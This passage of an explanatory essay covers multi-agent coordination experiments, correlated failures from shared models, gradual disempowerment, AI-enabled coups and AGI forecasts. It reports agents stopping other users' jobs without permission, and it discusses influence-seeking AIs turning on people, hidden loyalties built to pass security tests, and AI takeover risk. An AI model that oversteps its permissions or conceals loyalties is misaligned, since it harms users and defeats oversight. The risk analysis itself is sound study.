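The agents in those teams shared a goal, but agents that book appointments or spend money for different people may have different goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this in 77 simulated scenarios where users had to share something scarce. They compared a single coordinator that served all the users with a team of agents, one per user, that could message each other.

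The scenarios came in four settings. In one, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers wanted their corrections added to a shared program before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table gives results for two of the five models. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible, and the last row shows how often the clinic both saw an urgent patient in time and found a new slot for the patient who was displaced.

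| Setting | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Program corrections | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the fourth setting, assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but it often ordered before reading its messages and had the request in view in only 47–67% of cases, depending on the model.

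Larger teams were also more passive. When the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. By contrast, agents from OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run.

The remedies were simple but differed between settings. At the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95.3%, above the coordinator's. In the fourth setting, the researchers reran cases in which Opus 5 teams had ignored the request. The teams honoured it in 45.5% of reruns with no changes, and in 73.1% of reruns in which the software made the agent read its messages before ordering.

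A designer can add such rules to a system that one company controls. Adding them is harder when agents from many companies meet on a public website, where there may be no one with the authority to appoint a leader. There may be no single coordinator either, because rivals would not trust it with their plans.

### When institutions rely on the same model

When thousands of institutions use the same software, a single fault can affect all of them on the same day. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

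That update was not an AI model, but a bug in one model could similarly cause failures in every system that depends on it, as the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh points out in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024).

A shared model can also do harm without crashing, by making the same mistaken judgement everywhere. Suppose ten banks each wrongly refuse loans to 10% of the people who would repay them. If the banks' mistakes are independent, only one good borrower in 10 billion will be refused by all ten. If the banks all follow the same model, one in ten will be. Each bank makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, so none of them has any reason to notice that some borrowers are now refused everywhere.

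Identical agents can get in each other's way, too. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents chose between two services without seeing each other's choices. One service could complete six jobs and the other two, so eight agents could have succeeded. But the agents had the same instructions and had all been told that the larger service had just completed a job. When all nine chose it, they completed six jobs and left the other service idle. If each had chosen the larger service with a probability of 81%, they would have completed about 7.3 jobs on average.

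Sharing a model also has advantages. Its developer can fix a mistake for every customer at once, and a small hospital may get a far better model than it could build. The danger is greatest where nobody has kept another way to do the work. A hospital that still has paper forms, and staff who know how to use them, can keep operating if the model fails for a day.

### How people could gradually lose influence

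If AI does the work for long enough, there may be no such staff left. Some researchers think people could lose control of their institutions in this way without any AI seizing it.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano thought things would probably not go wrong through a sudden attack by a malicious AI, and described a failure in two parts. In one part, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper", AI makes society much better at achieving whatever people can measure, while people gradually lose the ability to get what they actually want. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes without making anyone safer.

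In a scenario called "going out with a bang", training produces some AIs that try to gain influence, because behaviour that gains influence tends to spread, as it does in economies and ecosystems. These AIs are useful while things go well. During a crisis such as a war, many of them could fail or turn on people at once, and by then society might depend on them too much to recover.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the slower story in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument has six steps:

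1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly by deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems need their work. A king who needs farmers and soldiers has a reason not to let them starve.
3. As AI takes over that work, people lose influence of both kinds.
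4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively. If an app earns more when people can't put it down, AI can make it harder to put down.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them.
6. If all these systems drift away from people's interests together, people may end up unable to influence anything important, or even to feed themselves.

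For this to happen, an AI only has to be a better bargain than the person it replaces. It doesn't have to seek power or meet the collective standard. If an accountant costs $40 an hour and an AI does slightly worse work for $1, many employers will choose the AI, and the others may lose business to them.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes how the process could begin with individual users. Someone who works with an AI may produce more than someone who works alone, but the results may reflect values the person doesn't hold. If people who work this way outcompete everyone else, more and more important work will reflect those values.

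Countries that depend on oil offer a partial comparison for how AI could change governments. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments with plenty of oil money have less reason to look after their citizens, and that the same could become true of governments living on taxes from AI. It proposes passing a tax on AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so. Oil does not always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has saved much of the money for its citizens. This suggests that institutions can survive such a change if they are strong beforehand, which is also a reason to act early.

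### Whether wealth, votes and loyal AI would protect people

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson doubts that people would lose their economic power, because those who stop earning wages can still own companies and have AI invest for them. If AIs somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. People who stayed rich would also decide what culture to pay for.

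Davidson's main objection is that if developers can build AI that is truthful and does what its users want, politicians and company heads could ask it whether they were about to lose control, and then change course. They would have time to do this because the process is slow. Davidson guesses that if AI did what its developers intended, everyone losing power would be about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power in a few people.

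Defenders of the argument reply that shares and benefits have value only while a state enforces people's rights to them. Someone who lives entirely on savings might starve if they lost them, but someone who could still work would not. The defenders also ask whom a government's AI would serve. If it served the institution, the government's human leaders might keep their titles but lose their power, like the British monarch, who still signs laws but no longer decides what they say.

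The example of the monarchy supports both sides. British kings knew they were losing power, and one fought a civil war over it and was executed. But they had no truthful adviser with a superhuman grasp of politics. Even so, knowing about a danger is not always enough to avoid it. A government may see that it relies too much on AI and carry on because its rival does the same. Davidson expects the few leading states and companies to be able to reach an agreement. The less likely that is, the more worrying gradual disempowerment becomes, even if AI is loyal.

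People might also rely on the law. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that they will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that institutions protect a weak party only while the strong party would lose a lot by breaking the rules, compared with what it could gain. If people could no longer inflict such losses, another AI or a restraint built into the first one would have to enforce the law, and people's protection would depend on whether that enforcer cared about them.

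Gradual scenarios also assume that AI keeps improving without interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes this observation about both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh. If progress stopped while employers still needed most workers, governments would still need the taxes those workers pay.

### How a small group could take power

A few people could also use AI to take power deliberately. Rulers and plotters have always needed helpers, who can refuse. In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but officers of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

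Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12%. If obedient AI replaced all but three, the chance would rise to about 73%.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could also build secret loyalties into AI systems, such as military robots that pass every security test. The report is mainly about AI that surpasses top experts in areas such as weapons development and strategy, but an AI that replaces a clerk or a guard only needs to do the job about as well as the person did.

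Merely competent AI systems might be able to carry out mass surveillance. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and many more informers. Enough copies of an AI that read private messages no better than an average Stasi officer could watch a whole country, and unlike human officers, they would not get tired or warn friends.

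Using force is harder to automate. Plotters without capable robots or armed drones would still need soldiers to occupy buildings and arrest people, so AI of human ability might greatly reduce the number of helpers they need, but they would still need some. Their opponents may have AI too, although it will be of little use if the plotters control the computers it runs on.

Developers could train AI to refuse to help with a coup, which would preserve some of the protection that reluctant officers provide. This works only if the people in charge cannot secretly remove the training, so several people with different interests would have to approve changes, and outsiders would have to test the AI for hidden loyalties. However, an AI that decides for itself which orders are lawful may refuse a lawful one.

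### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh calls a sudden takeover by a superintelligence a "decisive" risk. An "accumulative" risk comes from smaller harms that weaken society over time, until an event it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made people distrust the news, criminals have taken over millions of household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Attackers then use AI to cut off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots begin. People no longer believe official announcements, so governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

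No system in the story has to be more capable than humanity, or even cause more than one kind of damage. The story also differs from gradual disempowerment, which could happen while the power stayed on and the economy grew.

Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites how COVID-19 spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. Those connections also let scientists in different countries share data on the virus, and the first vaccines were in use within a year. COVID-19 is good evidence that a local crisis can become global, but much weaker evidence that the world could not recover.

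Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could predict how so many small harms would combine, and answers that this is a reason to monitor them. Preventing a decisive catastrophe might require central control over the most advanced AI, but for accumulative risk Kasirzadeh proposes separate bodies that each watch one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses that could spread from one bank to the rest.

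## When it might happen: what experts and forecasting panels say

Most people who give a date for powerful AI use the individual standard, meaning they predict when an AI will match or beat one person at most kinds of work. Very few predict when AI will outperform what all people can do together. A forecast of AGI by 2030 is therefore not a forecast that AI will outperform eight billion people combined by then.

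Even forecasts of superintelligence often compare AI with individual humans. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of 170 experts from 2012 and 2013. It asked when AI would do most jobs at least as well as a typical human, and then how soon afterwards it would greatly surpass "every human in most professions". The median answers to the second question were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within 30.

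Forecasters may also have quite different events in mind. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists several things people call "timelines", including the time until AI takes over AI research, until people can no longer change the outcome, and until AI is visibly in charge.

### Predictions by individuals

Elon Musk said at Davos in January 2026 that AI would be smarter than all of humanity collectively by about 2030 or 2031, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Predicts AI Will Outpace Human Intelligence by 2026*. He thought AI might be smarter than any single human by the end of 2026.

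According to Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026), Elon Musk told The Economist in July that AI would exceed humanity's total intelligence, in which he included knowledge, behaviour and culture, in about five years. News reports do not always distinguish between exceeding the intelligence of one human and exceeding that of all humans combined. Ingham's *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (2026) covered a five-year forecast from the same month, but its headline does not make clear which of the two Musk meant.

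Musk had made similar forecasts earlier. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes one from April 2024, in which he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, and that the total "sentient compute" of AI would exceed that of all humans in five years, or about 2029. The first prediction did not come true. Musk was still saying "five years" for the second more than two years later, so its date had slipped by more than two years. In August 2026 he added that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

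Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, Kanchwala (2026) reported in October in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Shane Legg, another co-founder, provisionally puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's November article *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses "Minimal AGI" for an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do.

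In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview published in November, Christiano gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen. He described superintelligence as systems much better than humans at almost everything, which humans would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. This is closer to the collective standard than most definitions, although he did not say how many humans would be competing or how well organised they would be.

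Christiano also said that the risk of AI taking over within a year was more like 10% than 1%. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) omits the comparison with 1%, which makes his estimate sound more exact than it was.

The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, as he explains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil estimate the chance that an AI-driven surge in AI research will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%.

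### Metaculus and the expert panel

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from many volunteers. Nearly 2,000 of them have forecast when AGI will arrive, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In February 2026, their combined forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Forecasts have moved much closer since 2020, when the median was about 50 years away, but both of the 2026 dates were two years later than they had been a year before.

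80,000 Hours thinks the four-part Metaculus definition is both too strict and too lenient. An AI that could do every office job would fail if it could not control a robot, but an AI could pass without being able to manage a long project or make a scientific discovery.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that answers questions about AI every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* how they recruited 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting political and economic events.

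*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports results from April and May 2026. An AI counts as AGI if it is on sale to customers, costs no more than five times as much as a person, and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

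These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't. If we treat the median answers as one person's forecast, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. The overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5).

| Forecaster | When made | Milestone | Forecast | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
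| Musk | January 2026 | Smarter than all of humanity collectively | 2030 or 2031 | Collective |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI, including control of robots | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | Individual |
| Panel's experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI beats top professionals at non-physical work | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | Individual |
| Panel's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 | Individual |
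| Musk | July 2026 | Exceeds humanity's total intelligence | About 2031 | Collective |
| Musk | August 2026 | Superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | Not specified |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range | 2028 or 2029 | Individual |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence that humans could hardly compete with or control | About 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown | Close to collective |
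| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Not specified |
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 | Individual |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | More competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Individual |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Same | About 20% before 2029 | Individual |

Some of these forecasts are more compatible than their dates suggest. Legg's date of 2028 and the panel's date of 2050 could both be right, because an AI might do what most people can do decades before it beats top professionals in every desk job. But Kokotajlo's and Erdil's probabilities cannot both be right.

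### How the wording changes the answer

The largest known effect of wording comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. AI Impacts asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations.

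An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so an AI that could do every task could do every occupation. The difference between the two milestones therefore can't explain the 69-year gap between their forecasts. 80,000 Hours suggests that some respondents may have pictured jobs that people would keep anyway, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought carefully. Respondents also gave about a 25% chance that AI could do every task by the early 2030s, but their median chance that it could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was only 5%.

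Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts has found that people consistently give later forecasts when asked how likely something is by a fixed year than when asked for the year by which it has a 50% chance of happening.

Analysts must then turn thousands of answers into one date. Each researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the analysts fitted a curve to each researcher's answers before combining the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. Suppose three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 5%, 20% and 80%. The median is 20% and the mean is 35%, and either would be a fair headline figure.

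Survey answers are sometimes mistaken for probabilities. In an early survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, and the average expert expected 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then changed the wording after critics objected. The two are different, just as expecting a candidate to get 23% of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 23% chance of winning.

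### Who answers, and what they gain

People who choose to attend a conference on AGI probably take AGI more seriously than other researchers do. Such attendees made up 72 of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey. Their median date for AI that could do most jobs was 2040, compared with 2050 for the most-cited AI researchers. They also gave a 90% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of such AI being built, while the most-cited researchers gave 50%. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited researchers replied, and we do not know what the other 71 thought.

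Metaculus seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI, which may skew its forecasts. AI Impacts reduced this problem in its 2023 survey by inviting thousands of published researchers, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. But a researcher who knows a lot about one kind of algorithm may never have studied how quickly the whole field is moving. Superforecasters are good at forecasting but often know less about AI.

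Leaders of AI companies can see models that nobody else has seen, so they may know better than anyone when AGI will arrive. They also have reasons to predict rapid progress, since investors are more likely to pay for data centres if they think AGI is close. This makes their forecasts weaker evidence, but the forecasts could still be correct.

### Questions that nobody can settle

A forecast is hard to check if nobody can tell whether the event has happened. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. AGI may still be decades away under the panel's definition, but if both men are right by their own definitions, every forecast that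 puts it after 2026 is too late.

The Forecasting Research Institute decides whether an AI counts as AGI by a majority vote of its panel. Votes can be counted, but panellists may raise their standards as AI improves, so an AI they would have called AGI in 2020 might not get a majority in 2030.

The collective standard is even harder to apply, because a fair trial would cost billions of dollars and Musk has not proposed any test of his own. If he announced in 2031 that AI had passed humanity's total intelligence and Marcus denied it, nobody could show who was right.

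### How to score a forecast

When a question has a clear answer, forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability somebody gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

For example, experts on the panel run by Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance that AI would help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems with a prize of $1 million each. The writer Benjamin Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. AI solved one in September 2026 by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down. The experts' score is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, and Todd's is (1 − 0.07)² = 0.86.

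The experts scored better, but they had given AI 13 more years, which made their question easier. A single score also doesn't show who is the better forecaster. An event with a 7% chance happens about one time in 14, so a good forecaster will sometimes score very badly.

Over many questions, the Brier score (lower is better) rewards people for saying what they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% will score 0.21 on average. One who exaggerates and says 100% will average 0.30, and one who says 50% will average 0.25.

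Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050, so researchers also ask about near-term events. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which people predicted a single year of progress.

### How accurate past forecasts have been

Experts have a mixed record in other fields. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected Cold War analysts disagreed about almost everything important. Tetlock then collected forecasts from nearly 300 experts over about two decades. On average, the experts barely beat random guessing and failed to beat simple rules such as assuming that current trends would continue. In later forecasting tournaments, he identified a small group of much more accurate people, whom he called superforecasters.

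Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what the leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

The table shows some of the forecasts he discusses. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test. The task length is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The forecast about the mathematics problem comes from AI Impacts' newer survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024.

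| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Task length | About 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | About 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Famous unsolved mathematics problem | About 2054 (median researcher) | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

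Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's but still much too low. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest task length recorded was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model, already close to the year-end forecast.

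These five misses have a common cause, so they are not independent evidence. AI progress sped up in 2024, and many forecasters expected it to slow down again. Someone who made that one mistake would have underestimated progress on nearly every question about capability.

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that it has had none. The panel's definition of AGI requires AI to do whole jobs, so the fact that test scores rose faster than forecast does not show that the panel's date of 2050 is too late.

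Famous predictions have often erred in the other direction, expecting progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the most prominent. Five had come due by September 2026, and only one was right, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses included Musk's prediction for 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Five bold predictions are a small and unusual sample, and pass-or-fail grades don't show how far off each one was. If an executive predicts that something will happen in one year, a professor predicts 20, and it happens in two, the executive missed the deadline but was far closer.

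Forecasters may also be better at predicting technology than politics. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo imagined the next five years of AI. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, AI agents and the approximate size of the largest training runs, but most of his political and cultural predictions failed.

Many forecasts of AI assume that nobody will slow it down. Christiano states that condition, and AI Impacts asked researchers to suppose that science would continue without disruption. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. If governments did so, advanced AI would arrive later than forecast, even if everyone had judged the technology correctly.

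According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), specialised AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody knows how much of this skill carries over to unusual questions, so the systems may be no better than people at predicting superintelligence.

### The case for later dates

Expectations of human-level AI have a long history of disappointment. Müller and Bostrom note that predictions tend to put it about 25 years away, no matter when people make them. Many experts have also doubted that it would happen soon, or at all. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research, 41% of respondents thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought it would take more than 50 years.

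The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of such predictions, points out that AI still makes things up and has not written novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. He offered to bet Musk a million dollars against both Musk's 2024 forecast and his August 2026 one, and says Musk never responded. Fortune reports that Bill Gates thinks AI is moving faster than he expected, and that this is why nobody can know whether it will replace workers in one year or ten.

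One of Patel's readers, who uses AI at work every day, wrote that it was nothing like what Patel described. Patel largely agrees. He thinks AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and notes that a model that can solve a Millennium Prize problem cannot edit his videos. He still expects superintelligence by 2030 because he thinks AI will first become good at AI research, where progress is easy to measure. Another critic replied that most of the work is choosing measures an AI cannot cheat on.

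Sceptics make their strongest argument when they distinguish tests from jobs. A test has a fixed set of questions and a known way to mark them, whereas a manager may spend a week finding out what the problem is. AI's mathematical results have weakened the claim that it can only repeat what people already know, but they are little evidence of how soon it could run a hospital. The collective standard is further away still, because an AI would have to beat whole organisations, many of which already use AI.

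Erdil accepts that AI may improve very quickly, but his median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game in the large online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Both predictions for 2027 can be checked by the end of that year, unlike most forecasts about AI and humanity as a whole.

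## When it might happen: forecasts from trends and models

Forecasters who use a mathematical model have to show how they get from evidence to a date. They pick something they can measure, estimate how fast it is growing, decide what level corresponds to a milestone, and calculate when the trend will reach that level. Anyone who disagrees with one of these choices can change it and see how far the date moves.

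The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is one of the most detailed models of this kind. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues, who also produced the scenario AI 2027, use it to predict four milestones:

- **Automated Coder (AC):** an AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI.
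- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI matches or beats the leading human experts at nearly every kind of mental work.
- **Superintelligence (ASI):** at virtually all cognitive tasks, AI exceeds the best people by twice as much as the best people exceed the median professional.

Coding comes first because AI researchers test their ideas by writing and running programs. An AC would let a company set up experiments much faster, but somebody would still have to decide which experiments were worth running. The project calls skill at choosing experiments "research taste", and a SAR would have as much of it as the best human researcher.

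The forecasters say that data support only some of the model's numbers and that the rest are intuitive guesses. They also use their judgement to adjust the model's results before publishing a forecast. Since August 2026, their dates have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

### Extrapolating task length

The model originally relied on METR's measurements of task length. These measure how long skilled people need for tasks that AI completes at a set success rate, either 50% or 80%. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of these data, reports that METR used to estimate that task length doubled every seven months, but that it has recently doubled about every three and a half months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

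To turn this trend into a date, a forecaster has to guess what task length an AC would need. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his guess from three years to one year of work, at 80% reliability. A working year is about 2,000 hours, and METR's longest measurement in May 2026 was 3.1 hours. Getting from 3.1 to 2,000 hours takes 9.3 doublings, which at four months each would take 37 months, until June 2029. With his earlier three-year guess, the date would be about six months later. With the one-year guess and seven months per doubling, it would be late 2031.

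The AI Futures Model allows the growth rate of AI task length to change over time. Growth could slow if companies run short of chips, electricity or money, or speed up because AI is starting to help with AI research. Steady doubling also could never produce an AI that beats people at tasks of every length, because such an AI would have no finite task length. The forecasters therefore usually assume that each doubling takes less time than the last, though they say that people strongly disagree about how much less.

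The length of task that AI can complete also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI can handle software tasks about 20 times longer than METR's if a program can easily check the result. For randomly chosen tasks from inside AI companies, it estimates that AI can handle tasks only a third to half as long as METR's. If an AI succeeded half the time on METR's ten-hour tasks, it might do equally well on 200-hour tasks that are easy to check, but only on three- to five-hour tasks from a company's ordinary work.

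Epoch AI similarly found that several measures of capability rose faster after companies released the first reasoning models in 2024, but warned that the same speed-up may not have occurred on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November, after METR's researchers had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, AI models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing a good test takes research taste, so this result matters more for the SAR milestone than for AC.

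### Extrapolating uplift and revenue

In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters added two other ways to estimate when an AC would arrive. They prefer the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they track uplift minus one, which is the part that AI adds. Kokotajlo's middle estimates in August 2026 give a date as follows:

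1. Coding uplift is now 2, so uplift minus one is 1.
2. An AC would provide an uplift of about 20, so uplift minus one would be 19.
3. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, because 2^4.25 is about 19.
4. Each doubling takes five months, so an AC is about 21 months away, in May 2028.

Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter most.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
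|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| An AC needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Each doubling takes 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| Each doubling takes 10 months | 4.25 | Early 2030 |

Estimates of today's uplift vary widely. An experiment by METR gave figures between 1.04 and 1.2. METR (2026) considers this a likely underestimate, because developers tended to leave out the tasks they expected AI to help with most. Anthropic employees' estimates averaged 4 in an April survey, but people who build AI may overestimate how much it helps them. In a note published by METR, Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies an uplift of more than 2 for individual researchers.

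The doubling time also depends partly on judgement. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. The forecasters raised this to 3.5 months because the latest model had arrived ahead of the usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

The other new method uses revenue. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. They then guess how much a company would earn when it has just built an AC. Revenue is easy to measure but hard to interpret. In December 2025 the project calculated that if AI revenue of $20 billion kept growing 4.1-fold a year, it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world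 economy, around the end of 2031. Every earlier fast-growing technology industry has eventually levelled off. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, attributes the recent acceleration in revenue to Anthropic, and notes that the company's growth might slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But he chose the inputs for all three methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be.

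### How AI research could speed itself up

These simple extrapolations don't fully account for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Whether this process would accelerate or slow down depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Suppose a company's hardware stays the same and only its software improves. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort would make the software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, researchers would have to quadruple cumulative effort to double efficiency.

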